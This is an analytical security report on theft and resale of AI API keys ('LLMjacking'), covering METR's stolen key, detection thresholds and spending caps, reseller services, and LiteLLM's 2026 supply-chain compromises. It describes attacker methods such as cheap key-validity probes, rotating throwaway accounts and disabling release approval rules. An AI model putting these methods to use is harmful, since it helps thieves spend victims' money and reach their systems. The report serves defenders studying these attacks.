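|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts already on the web | None listed |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | API keys for public models |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs from private models, or outputs that include a model's hidden reasoning | API keys for unreleased models, hidden reasoning, or models without their usual safeguards |
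| Highly sensitive information | A developer's training methods, release dates or internal incidents | None listed |

The researcher had no access to anything in the two most sensitive classes, so the server held no key to an unreleased model. The stolen key gave access only to models that any customer can use. A key from the "sensitive model access" class might have let the thief use a model with its safeguards removed for three weeks.

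According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published a month before the theft, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can send it requests or see its answers. Everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", and the team works in a private copy of METR's code.

Researchers normally reach models through a gateway, a server that holds the provider keys and forwards requests. According to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*, the documentation for that gateway, each model belongs to a group, and only members of the group can use it. The gateway gives the same error for a forbidden model as for one that doesn't exist, so nobody can discover an unreleased model by guessing names.

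These rules limited what someone could access with the stolen key but not how much they could spend. The researcher's copy of the key also worked without the gateway. METR's other defenses at the time included logins that required a passkey or physical security key, a list of approved devices, and central monitoring of logs from most of its platforms. Even with these defenses in place, the model provider would accept the key from a stranger's computer.

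An outside audit hadn't covered personal servers like this one either. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the design of the controls on METR's evaluation platform as of August 1, 2025, but not whether they worked over time. It excludes even developers' test environments, which are closer to the platform than a personal server is.

### Why METR missed the theft

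METR gives three reasons, and each suggests a different control.

Large evaluations use enormous numbers of tokens, and METR's staff were used to odd errors from providers, many of them unrelated to high usage. An alarm set at ten times normal spending would have caught the theft from the team in Mexico and rarely gone off otherwise. METR would have found it harder to choose a threshold. It hasn't published its normal usage, so suppose that legitimate spending on an account follows a bell curve with an average of $60,000 a day and a standard deviation of $30,000. The thief adds $28,571 a day.

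| Alarm | False alarms a year | Average time until it fires | Stolen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole account above $120,000 a day | 8 | 7 days | About $190,000 |
| Whole account above $90,000 a day | 58 | 2 days | About $60,000 |
| One key, normally $200 a day, above $2,000 | Only when its owner starts a large job | Under 2 hours | About $1,800 |

Somebody has to check every alarm against the evaluations running at the time, and people stop checking after a few dozen false alarms. Watching each key separately works much better if each researcher or program has its own. The providers' usage reports can support this. Anthropic's *Cost and usage reporting in Console* describes a breakdown by key, down to the minute, and OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* explains how to view one user's activity. METR hasn't named the provider in this case or said whether other staff used the same key.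 If they did, METR could not have used the method in the last row of the table.

METR identified the theft by working out that the extra usage didn't belong to any evaluation. A company could check for unexplained usage every day. METR's gateway can now break usage down by user, team and job, and has logged the token counts needed for this since September 18, 2026. If someone sent requests directly to the provider with a stolen key, the provider would log them but the gateway wouldn't, so comparing the two totals would reveal them. METR's documentation still explains how researchers can bypass the gateway with their own keys, which would cause false alarms if those keys drew on the same account.

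Not everyone who used METR's usage dashboard could see how many requests had hit a rate limit, either. A thief and legitimate jobs that share a limit can together exceed it, so a rise in refused requests may be an early sign of theft. METR doesn't say whether refusals rose in March. Showing the number on everyone's dashboard wouldn't cause false alarms, but someone would have to look at it. An automatic alarm would probably go off during most large evaluations. It could be limited to times when no large job is running, but then it would miss a thief who is active during one.

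A spending chart does not show refused requests, because METR's gateway records their cost as zero. According to the same documentation, METR chose not to set an alarm for periods when no requests arrive in its database, because on a quiet system the alarm "couldn't tell an outage from a lull".

Finally, the credits were free, so there was no bill to question, and METR says that at the time it had no way to put a spending limit on keys like this one. With a daily cap of $2,000, the thief would have reached the limit in about 1 hour and 40 minutes each day, and three weeks of theft would have come to $42,000 at most. The researcher's agents would also have stopped working each day once the cap was reached, which might have exposed the theft within a day or two.

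A spending cap that is too low stops legitimate work. A daily cap of $2,000 would seldom interrupt one researcher's agents, but it would halt the evaluations on the hypothetical $60,000-a-day account before 1 a.m. A cap high enough to let those evaluations finish would leave room for the thief's spending on most days. Keys for small jobs therefore need their own low caps.

METR's gateway now estimates the cost of most requests, including free ones, from a public price list, so a day of unusual use can show up in the estimates even if no one is billed. The documentation doesn't connect this feature to the theft. The gateway publishes no costs for models whose details are secret, so this method doesn't cover the most sensitive models.

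### What METR did next

After METR traced the key's use to the researcher's server, it revoked all of the researcher's access, shut down the server and copied its disk for examination. It replaced every credential on the server because an intruder who could log in might have read any of them. It also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop and alerted the AI company that had supplied the credits.

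METR made further changes after the theft and the May incident. Several of them bear directly on stolen keys.

| Change | Effect on a theft like this one |
|---|---|
| Stricter rules on putting METR credentials on outside machines | Fewer keys where METR can't protect them |
| Security review before researchers put an app on the internet | A chance to find a missing login check |
| Spending alerts on keys, where possible | Earlier discovery, if someone acts on the alert |
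| Monitoring for unusual key use, and fewer meaningless alerts | Earlier discovery |
| Shorter credential lifetimes | A copied key stops working sooner |
| Narrower permissions | Less for a stolen credential to open |

None of these changes puts a hard limit on spending. Shorter lifetimes would have helped less than usual here, because the thief had a separate login to the server and could have gone back for the next key. The rule about outside machines looks like the most useful change, since it would have kept the key off that server, but it works only if every researcher follows it.

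METR searched for further damage by hand and with AI agents, and its security consultant, Calif, made its own assessment. Neither found any compromise beyond the one API key. However, METR was paying Calif and hasn't published the logs. METR also showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with before publication and made minor wording changes in response. The embarrassing parts of the account are easier to believe than the reassuring ones, because METR had little reason to invent a carelessly run server or three weeks of inattention.

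A single case also can't establish how often this happens, because organizations that never notice a theft have nothing to publish, and many that do notice don't disclose it. But this case shows that an organization with a security program, a recent audit and a carefully designed system of access classes can lose a key this way and not notice for weeks.

In *METR DFIR Role*, Ottenheimer (2026) mocked METR for advertising a computer forensics job in the same week, and pointed out that the monitoring tools named in the advertisement were in place while the thief used the key. METR's 2025 audit confirms that it already had at least one of them, the log monitor Datadog. But software that monitors METR's own systems would not detect requests sent from the thief's computer to the model provider. The criticism is stronger when applied to the provider's usage figures, which METR's staff could have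 compared with their own work.

### The May campaign and the misplaced data

In early May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They used AI agents heavily to search for weaknesses. They tried passwords leaked from other services, requested access tokens, scanned each new service METR put online and sent staff deceptive messages. METR turned off nearly all its public services and suspended its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

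Around the same time, a bug in METR's public website for reading evaluation transcripts let visitors read unpublished results. The site accepted database queries from anyone and was supposed to restrict them to published data. The database was meant to hold nothing more sensitive than results from public models, but METR had accidentally put some outputs from the "sensitive model access" class in it.

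Exploiting the bug did not require a stolen credential. The bug alone would have exposed unpublished results about public models, which METR could have accepted. The misplaced outputs made the exposure serious because METR had protected the database according to what it believed was inside.

An independent security researcher found the bug and told METR, which took the query service offline and paid a reward. The hackers had probed the service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read any private data. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, work out which records mattered and download them without causing an error message. METR calls this highly unlikely. It has since expanded its logging of database queries, so its records from May were presumably less detailed than it now wants.

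METR took the query service down with everything else in the emergency shutdown, then restored it a few days later without having found the bug. The hackers didn't try to exploit the bug again. METR now runs public services in an environment separate from its internal systems, so a mistake in one of them should no longer expose internal data.

That separation still relies on people putting data in the right place. Administrators who add a model to METR's gateway must now record whether its answers include its raw reasoning, which is one of the things that make outputs sensitive. Older models without a label appear as "unknown", and the documentation includes a warning not to read that as "no". If the rule for which other models may read a model's transcripts is malformed, the gateway blocks all other models from reading them until an administrator fixes the rule.

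## The resale of stolen access to AI models

Whoever stole METR's key may have wanted to use the models or to sell access to them. Sysdig, a cloud security company, first described a theft for resale in May 2024. It coined the name LLMjacking for using stolen credentials to run AI models at the owner's expense (LLM stands for large language model). *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) reported that the thieves had copied cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They used a script that could test credentials against ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock.

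The tests cost the thieves nothing and drew little attention. On Bedrock, they set the maximum length of a Claude model's answer to minus one tokens. AWS rejected the number as out of range, an error that showed the credential worked and the model was enabled. They also checked whether prompt logging was on. Some of their requests came through what looked like an open-source proxy, a server that can pass many users' requests through a pool of accounts without revealing the credentials. Brucato took this as a sign that the thieves were selling access, though Sysdig didn't report seeing a sale.

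Sysdig estimated that such a theft could cost the victim over $46,000 a day in the worst case. Claude 2 cost an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, and the quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, so using the full quota in four regions would cost $32 a minute, or $46,080 a day. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for newer models. By then, some thieves were enabling models that the victim had never enabled. Some were also deleting the settings for prompt logging, whereas earlier thieves had avoided accounts that logged prompts.

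### Thieves, resellers and Jet Night

A stolen API key has resale value because it works immediately from anywhere, and a reseller can share it among hundreds of customers. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the demand to the rising cost of the best models and regional restrictions on their use. It adds that many providers bill periodically and don't cap an account's token use, to avoid interrupting work with unpredictable demands. The owner may therefore discover the theft only after the thief has used many tokens.

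Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2, 2026) draws on cases that its incident response firm, Mandiant, handled in 2026. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes the main figures, which are charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access.

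Google found that criminals divide the work, with one set stealing the credentials, most often cloud keys, GitHub tokens or active login sessions. A group that Google calls UNC6993 got into one company through a badly configured service account key. The group also ran a fake sign-up page that persuaded people to visit the real AI service, copy the data containing their access token and paste it into the page. The token let the group skip the password and second-factor checks because the victims had already passed them.

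Resellers, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", pool stolen keys, measure each subscriber's use and hide where the requests come from. One such service, Jet Night, sells unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month. Google believes it runs on stolen keys, according to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026). *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in one incident the service shifted almost $1 million in model costs to a single company. Covering that amount would take a month's fees from about 16,700 subscribers, which makes Google's belief plausible.

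A low price alone does not prove that a reseller is selling stolen access. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a reseller that charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, against $1.12 from the official service. Anyone can download and run GLM, so some of that discount could be legitimate.

Thieves value a credential for how much spending it allows, so a company with no interesting data can still have a valuable one. This is true even if the company doesn't use AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, the thieves turned on the AI service in the victim's cloud account themselves.

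### Less than five minutes to lose $10,000

In the Jet Night case, someone made more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, connects these calls to the bill of nearly $1 million. If the calls account for the whole bill, then in round numbers:

- 500,000 calls ÷ 28,800 seconds = about 17 calls a second
- $1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = $2 a call
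- $1,000,000 ÷ 8 hours = $125,000 an hour
- $10,000 ÷ $125,000 an hour = 0.08 hours, or 4 minutes 48 seconds

To limit the loss to $10,000, the owner would have to notice the theft and disable the credential within that time (d + v in the earlier formula).

The assumption may be wrong, and the $1 million may have built up over more than the eight hours. At the invented prices in the Bedrock example, $2 buys about 500,000 input tokens and 33,000 output tokens, which is a lot for an average call. Google also describes its worst days as "exceeding $100,000", which would be an odd description if one victim lost ten times that in a working day. If those eight hours cost $100,000, each call cost 20 cents and the owner had 48 minutes.

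| Case | Cost per hour | Time to lose $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Jet Night, if eight hours cost $1 million | $125,000 | 4 min 48 s |
| Jet Night, if eight hours cost $100,000 | $12,500 | 48 min |
| A Polish taxi company | About $9,300 | 65 min |
| The developers in Mexico | $1,715 | 5 h 50 min |

The third row comes from a company's post on Google's developer forum, *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026). The company counted 1,041,183 requests in 90 minutes, about 193 a second, at an average of 1.3 cents each. An alarm based on call counts would have made this theft look 11 times as serious as Jet Night's, although it probably cost less per hour, so alarms should track tokens or estimated cost.

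If charges accrue at $125,000 an hour, even the fastest automated block in the Bedrock section, which has a five-minute delay, comes slightly too late. At $12,500 an hour the block comes in time, but a person might not respond soon enough. The requests to the taxi company's account began just after 3 a.m. Polish time and ended while most people were still asleep.

### What buyers use it for

Some people buy stolen access to save money, and others because the provider or a government won't let them have an account. Sysdig traced one set of requests to a student at a Russian university, who used stolen AWS credentials to get a Claude model's help with a chatbot for a degree project. It also described sales to people whom AI services had banned, since a reseller's customers don't need accounts of their own.

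About 95% of the prompts Sysdig examined in 2024 were role-playing conversations, mostly sexual. The sample probably underrepresents careful thieves, because it leaves out those who checked whether prompts were being logged and stayed away.

Buying through a reseller also hides the buyer's identity from the provider. The provider's records show the victim's account and the network address of the reseller's server. An investigator would need the reseller's records, if any exist, to find out who wrote a prompt.

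Stolen access can be used to attack other systems. Pogorelec describes research by the security company Bitsight, which followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. One seller on these forums offered MONST3R-AI, a tool that searches for weaknesses in other people's computers. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, a budget and a list of targets, and an AI agent scans the targets at the key owners' expense. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify.

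Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, argues that protecting keys also protects the wider public from cheap automated attacks. Protecting keys would help, but Bitsight found skilled criminals turning to open-weight models, which they can run on rented servers without a provider monitoring their use. They have to pay for the servers, so better key security would make their attacks more expensive but wouldn't stop them.

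### Signs of a stolen key

Defenders can't tell a thief from the owner by the credential alone, so they have to look for changes in its use, and each change can have an innocent cause.

| Signal | Why a thief causes it | Why the owner might |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in a new region | Each region has its own quota | A backup region takes over during an outage |
| A new model | Buyers want the best and most expensive models | Developers try each new release |
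| Sudden volume | Many subscribers share the key | A product launch, an evaluation or a program stuck repeating a request |
| First use of a dormant key | Thieves find forgotten keys in old code | A job that runs once a year |
| Requests for a single token | They test a key almost for free | Monitoring software checks that the model responds |

AWS trains investigators with an example in which someone harvests credentials through a flaw in a web application and uses Bedrock in several regions. The single-token test of a key is the most valuable sign because it can come before any serious spending. David reports that one group tested keys from public GitHub repositories this way and that the victim's detection tools missed it.

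Combining signals reduces false alarms, but by less than multiplying their rates would imply. Suppose the insurer sees a new region on 2% of days and a new model on 3%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide on 0.06% of days, or about once in four and a half years. They are likely to coincide more often than that, because a team that starts a new project may choose a new region and a new model on the same morning, and its volume will jump too.

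Elastic's published rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* flags anyone who uses a long-term access key to list the available models and then call one within 15 minutes. Most legitimate programs on Bedrock use temporary credentials, so this pattern is rare in a live system. The rule could also flag a developer trying Bedrock for the first time, and it would miss a thief who waits 20 minutes between listing the models and calling one.

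Thieves also adapt to monitoring. One created service accounts, used each briefly and then deleted it, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". The thief also watched the victim's billing page to track the growing cost. A new account has no past behavior to compare its activity with. However, the cloud platform's administrative log records the account's creation, and an alert on that event would come earlier than one on spending.

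Google advises treating any unauthorized activation of an AI service as a critical incident. A company that doesn't use AI models in its cloud account can go further and block AI services across the organization without interrupting legitimate work.

### Why pooled keys are harder to notice

A reseller with many keys can give each one a small share of the work. Suppose subscribers use $20,000 worth of model access a day. Sending every request through one key would set off its owner's alarm within hours, but spreading the requests evenly over 400 keys would cost each owner $50 a day.

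Suppose each owner normally spends $200 a day, with a standard deviation of $50, and sets an alarm at $350. If daily spending follows a bell curve, the owner's own use triggers the alarm about once every two years. The theft raises average spending to $250 a day, so the alarm goes off on about 2.3% of days and takes an average of 44 days to detect the theft. By then, the average loss is $2,200 per owner, or $880,000 across the 400 owners. Lowering the threshold to $300 would cut the average wait to about six days but cause about eight false alarms a year for every key.

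A company can look for use that matches none of its own work, as METR did, which helps here because it needs no threshold. The provider, unlike any single customer, could also notice one network address using keys from dozens of unrelated companies, although a reseller can rent more addresses to avoid this.

The Jet Night case doesn't fit this pattern, since one victim bore nearly the whole $1 million loss. But Mandiant investigates only the incidents that clients bring to it, and a company that loses $50 a day is unlikely to hire anyone. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* describes a Unit 42 case that also came to nearly $1 million, and the same selection applies there. These cases show how bad a theft can get, but not what a typical one costs or how many owners pay a slightly higher bill each month without investigating.

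Decoy servers record attacks without relying on victims to report them. Pillar Security set up fake AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions, which it linked to an operation that finds, tests and resells access. Sysdig reports that the operation's marketplace sold the access through Telegram and Discord. However, the sessions were attempts on decoys, and one attacker can account for thousands.

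### Alerts and hard caps

A false alert only wastes someone's time, but reaching a hard cap stops the owner's programs, so the right cap depends on how much harm an outage would do.

Suppose the insurer estimates that losing its claims assistant for a day costs $15,000 in staff time, and that an overnight theft without a cap would cost $100,000. If legitimate use would hit a $2,000 cap about once a year, that cap costs $15,000 a year in needless outages. It reduces the cost of a theft to $17,000, including the lost day, which saves $83,000. The cap therefore saves money on average only if the yearly chance of a theft is above 18%. A $10,000 cap that legitimate use reaches once in ten years costs $1,500 a year and saves $75,000 per theft, so a 2% chance is enough to justify it. The best cap for a busy key is well above its normal use, while the cap for an idle key can be close to zero.

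The assistant can stop running even without a cap. Brucato noted that a thief who uses up the quota also locks out the owner. In the forum post *Unexpected €5k Gemini API spike in under 1 hour*, a small company reported that its access was still blocked after the suspected theft and that it still owed the balance.

Some customers have also been charged far more than their spending caps. Tom's Hardware reported an $18,000 bill on an account with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap, after an attacker sent 60,000 requests with a forgotten public key. Several customers said that automated systems raised their spending limits during the abuse, to as much as $100,000, according to Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (2026). Automatic increases may help a customer whose usage is growing, but they also let a thief keep spending after reaching the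 original limit. Customers can therefore rely on a limit only if the provider can't raise it without their consent.

### When the provider and the customer disagree

Providers usually bill the customer for stolen usage, and the customer has to dispute the charges afterwards. When the developers in Mexico disputed their bill, a Google representative cited the company's shared responsibility model, according to Tom's Hardware. Under such a model, the provider protects its platform, while customers are responsible for their own credentials and settings.

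There is a case for charging customers when their stolen keys are used, because only the customer can keep a key out of public code, and a provider that refunded every disputed charge would invite false claims. But the provider sees the traffic as it happens, decides which limits to offer and can stop an extreme jump in use within seconds. It also sets the price, and the computing power that the thief used presumably cost it less than the amount on the bill.

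David advises companies to treat AI keys like credit cards, but in the United States the keys lack the legal protection that cards have. A cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges is generally limited to $50, whereas an API customer has to rely on the contract and the provider's goodwill.

The provider also judges the dispute, at least at first, and its own reviews may conflict. By the Polish taxi company's account, Google's Trust and Safety team flagged its project for abuse, while the billing review found "no evidence of abuse" in the same 90 minutes. The post doesn't include Google's account. To show that its programs didn't send the million requests, a customer in this position needs its own record of what they did send, kept somewhere the thief couldn't reach.

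## The LiteLLM gateway and its October 2026 compromise

An AI gateway, like the one METR's researchers normally use, keeps such a record. It holds the provider keys and issues its own keys, which work only at the gateway. An administrator can give each gateway key a budget, a rate limit, a list of permitted models and an expiry date. When a program sends a request, the gateway checks those limits, forwards the request with the provider's key and logs the cost under the team's name.

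LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that many teams run it themselves to reach OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their own models through one interface, so it holds the most valuable keys in their AI systems. An intruder started with a key that the developers had accidentally published and never revoked, and in October 2026 got malicious code into an official LiteLLM release.

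### Three teams on one provider account

In this hypothetical example, the insurer has one account at a model provider, with a hard cap of $20,000 a month. Three teams share the account through a gateway.

| Gateway key | Permitted models | Budget | Requests per minute | Expires after | Most a thief could spend in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims assistant | One | $400 a day | 300 | 90 days | $12,000 |
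| Fraud research | All | $6,000 a month | 60 | 30 days | $6,000 |
| Interns | One cheap model | $10 a day | 10 | 30 days | $300 |

Without the gateway, all three teams would use the provider's key. A thief who copied it from an intern's laptop and spent $500 an hour could use up the $20,000 in 40 hours, and the claims assistant would stop working for the rest of the month. With the gateway, the laptop holds a key that can spend only $10 a day, and only the interns lose access when the thief reaches that limit. The three budgets total $18,300 a month, so no team can use up the others' share of the account.

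The provider's bill shows only the total for one key, but the gateway's log breaks that total down by team. LiteLLM says the gateway can also record who started each request when several departments share one AI agent, which would help the insurer trace a strange request to a claims handler.

These limits and figures are only as good as the gateway's software. LiteLLM's incident reports describe three faults from 2026 that affected them:

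- In January, an error in the price list made some older versions lose track of the cost of newer models. The calls still went through, so a dollar budget might not have counted them.
- In February, keys permitted to use every Anthropic model couldn't use a new one for about three hours, because the gateway hadn't updated its list of Anthropic's models.
- In July, a fault stopped some requests from reusing text the model had already processed, which costs less than processing it again. Daily spending rose two- to threefold for the same work. A spending alarm could have gone off without any theft.

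The error message in the February case listed the models the key could use. That list helps an honest developer, but it would also help someone who had stolen the key. METR's gateway avoids this with its uniform error message.

### One server that reaches everything

The drawback of this arrangement is that one server now holds every provider key, and one administrator's credential, the master key, controls all the others. Someone with the master key could create a new gateway key with no spending limit. If the server stops, every team loses access to its models at once. This happened to one LiteLLM customer in September 2026, when a memory fault crashed the gateway dozens of times over three days.

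LiteLLM's setup examples use "sk-1234" as the master key, and some administrators never change it. The security company Wiz scanned gateways reachable from the internet, and The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that 294 of 3,074 accepted it. Wiz's own account, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), describes this tenth of gateways as accepting a default master key or requiring no login at all. The scan covered only exposed gateways, so it is weak evidence about those on private networks.

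Wiz also looked for ways an intruder could do more than run models at the owner's expense. Its researchers used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code and found that the custom code an administrator can add to check prompts could run with full control of the server. From there, the researchers could take the credentials that the server used for the company's cloud account. Shriki also reports that the part of the gateway that connects models to outside tools accepted any made-up token as a valid login. Wiz confirmed this flaw on hundreds of exposed gateways.

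Attackers were already breaking into such servers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks that Microsoft observed on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways. The attackers collected credentials, set up ways to get back in and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

The gateway's key check has also had a serious flaw. According to LiteLLM, an attacker could inject database commands through it in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. In March 2026 the company also found that some customers' prompt checks caused the gateway to write API keys in readable form into its spending logs, where administrators and anyone with access to a connected monitoring system could see them.

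In one month of 2026, LiteLLM released 79 security fixes. *August Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, counts 23 that protect credentials and other private data, and ten that strengthen quotas, budgets and rate limits. Customers running a version from a few months earlier therefore had weaker limits than their settings page showed, though the high count also partly reflects how hard people were looking for flaws.

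### From a published key to a malicious release

The October intruder first targeted the LiteLLM Agent Platform, not a gateway. The platform is an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose changes to code on GitHub. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's own account and replaces earlier updates that the company says were partly wrong.

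1. On May 27, 2026, someone uploaded a configuration file to one of LiteLLM's public repositories. It contained the master key to the company's own Agent Platform. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the upload and marked the exposed keys for revocation. Nobody revoked the master key.
2. On October 10, an intruder used that key to enter the Agent Platform and copied the GitHub token its agents worked with. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and opened every repository.
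3. The intruder added code to internal repositories that made the build system hand over its secrets. These included GitHub tokens for two engineers and credentials for other internal systems, where the intruder searched mainly for keys to AI models.
4. The intruder tried to make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository. Nobody approved the change, so the intruder used the owner's token to turn off the approval rule.
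5. On October 21, the intruder started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Version 1.107.0 appeared at 11:40 UTC.
6. LiteLLM's staff noticed shortly before 13:00. They froze the Python package at 13:23 and removed the Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software) by 14:20, after waking the people who had access to them.

Outside evidence supports parts of this account. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows* (Zanki, 2026) reports that the security company Socket found code stealing secrets in LiteLLM's GitHub repository 11 days before the release, which matches the account's date of October 10. LiteLLM therefore had 11 days to notice the theft from its build system.

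### Why each control failed

LiteLLM had a control at most of these steps.

| Control | Why it failed | What would have held |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of exposed keys | Staff marked the master key but didn't revoke it | Revoking it in May, then testing that it no longer worked |
| Limits on the agents' GitHub token | The token had all of the owner's access | A service account limited to the repositories the agents needed |
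| Second login check on the owner's account | GitHub issued the token after the owner had passed the check | No owner's token on the platform |
| Restricted changes to the release system | The owner's token could turn off the restriction | A rule that no GitHub account can change alone |
| Two-person approval | One intruder held both people's tokens | Approval from a physical device, under a rule the owner's token couldn't remove |

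#### Revocation

Better detection in May would have made no difference. LiteLLM noticed the exposure at once, so d in the loss formula was close to zero, but the key still worked 136 days later.

Overwriting the file gave little protection. GitHub can keep an overwritten version, and anyone who knows its identifier can open it. LiteLLM's account of the compromise links to the old version of this file. Someone might also have copied the key before the overwrite. Scanning programs that report leaked keys to their providers couldn't have helped, because LiteLLM's own server had issued this key and no outside company could disable it.

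A company can guard against this mistake by having whoever closes the incident send a request with the old key and check that the server refuses it. This takes a minute and would also reveal if someone had revoked the wrong key.

#### The owner's token

The agents needed to propose changes to code, but LiteLLM gave them a token that could also delete repositories and change security rules. The token was made for the owner's personal use of GitHub's command-line tool. A service account with access to only a few repositories would have kept the intruder out of the rest. It would also have made GitHub's log easier to interpret, because activity by the owner's account in many repositories looks like the owner's normal work.

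Narrower access might not have stopped the intruder completely. An agent usually proposes a change by uploading it to a separate branch of the repository, and the build system may run the code on that branch. An intruder with only that permission might still have stolen the secrets available to that one repository's builds, so the two engineers' tokens should not have been among them either.

GitHub asks people to confirm their identity again before some sensitive actions, such as changing an organization's settings. Jensen and Wang point out that this doesn't apply to command-line tokens. The owner had passed the second check when creating the token, so anyone who held it afterwards didn't have to. The stolen login sessions in Google's LLMjacking cases worked for the same reason.

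#### Approval by two people

Requiring two engineers to approve a release protects against one careless or dishonest engineer. It also protects against one stolen account, provided that stealing the second engineer's account takes a separate attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has a 5% chance of getting any one engineer's token. If thefts are independent, the chance of getting two engineers' tokens is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If both tokens are in the same build system, an intruder who gets in takes both, so the chance of getting both is about 5%. LiteLLM's second approval therefore added almost no protection once the intruder had reached the build system.

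LiteLLM normally required an engineer to start each release and a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve it. A copied token couldn't have replaced that device. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get more releases out, so any two engineers were enough to make a release.

But the stricter rule might only have slowed the intruder. GitHub enforced it, and the intruder could have changed it with the owner's token, which they had already used to turn off the restriction on the release system. Jensen and Wang believe the intruder preferred separate tokens because turning off more rules would have left conspicuous entries in the audit log. An alert on such entries, sent to people outside GitHub, could have helped, since the intruder had to turn off one rule. An approval step outside GitHub would have been stronger, because the intruder couldn't have changed it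 with the stolen tokens.

### What the malicious release took

The malicious code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if nobody had started the gateway. According to Cornelißen, it collected cloud credentials, login keys for other servers, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database. On a cloud server, it also requested the temporary credentials of the server's role from the cloud platform. It sent everything to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

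The gateway's limited keys did not protect against this. The interns' key in the example allows only $10 of spending a day, but the code took the provider's key behind it, which allows spending up to the account's $20,000 cap. If that key has no cap at the provider, no budget limits the thief's spending.

Some companies installed the malicious version without choosing to. LiteLLM's Docker images have both fixed labels, such as a version number, and moving ones, such as "latest". Three moving labels pointed to the malicious version, so a server set to fetch "latest" could have installed it during an ordinary restart. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

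*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. This count doesn't measure the number of victims, because one company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times in a day, and some downloads are made by services that only store copies.

The use of stolen credentials is better evidence of harm. According to Wiz, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models they could reach. Thieves do this to prepare for LLMjacking. LiteLLM had frozen the Python package at 13:23 UTC, and the testing began at about 16:10, so a company that learned of the problem when the package was frozen had less than three hours to replace its credentials. When Martin's article appeared on October 26, no affected organization had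 publicly confirmed a breach.

LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the compromised version on a connected computer to assume that every credential the computer could reach had been stolen, and to replace them all. It also removed all members from its own GitHub organization except one account it trusted, and began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers.

### The compromise in March

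Seven months earlier, attackers had published malicious versions of LiteLLM by a different route. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. The attackers had taken over Trivy and used it to obtain the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. SOCRadar, a security company, traces the whole chain to a credential that its owner had replaced but not fully revoked. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concluded that the attackers had apparently uploaded the packages to PyPI without going through the official release system.

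| | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Credential that started it | Replaced, but not fully revoked | Marked for revocation, but not revoked |
| How the attackers published | Direct upload with a stolen token | Through LiteLLM's own release system |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | 46,996 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Not affected | Affected |

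The March times come from Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*. The download count comes from CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool*, which gives the period as 46 minutes. Companies therefore downloaded the March versions about twice as fast as the October one. More of them may have stopped installing new versions automatically by October, but the time of day could also explain the difference.

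Months later, researchers estimated from the stolen data, rather than from downloads, that the March attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. SOCRadar describes a reconstruction that includes about 434,000 files from companies' build systems. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* instead refers to hundreds of thousands of build pipelines, which would be a much larger breach because one pipeline can produce many files. It also reports that researchers' estimates vary considerably.

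Dividing 46,996 downloads by 2,500 organizations gives about 19 downloads per organization. At the same ratio, the October release would have reached about 2,600 organizations. This is a very rough guess because the October release was available for longer, also spread through Docker images, and may have reached a different mix of users.

The March code also shows a limit of secrets vaults. According to a notice on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), the code tried to read secrets from AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's vault service. It could fetch any secret that the infected machine had permission to fetch.

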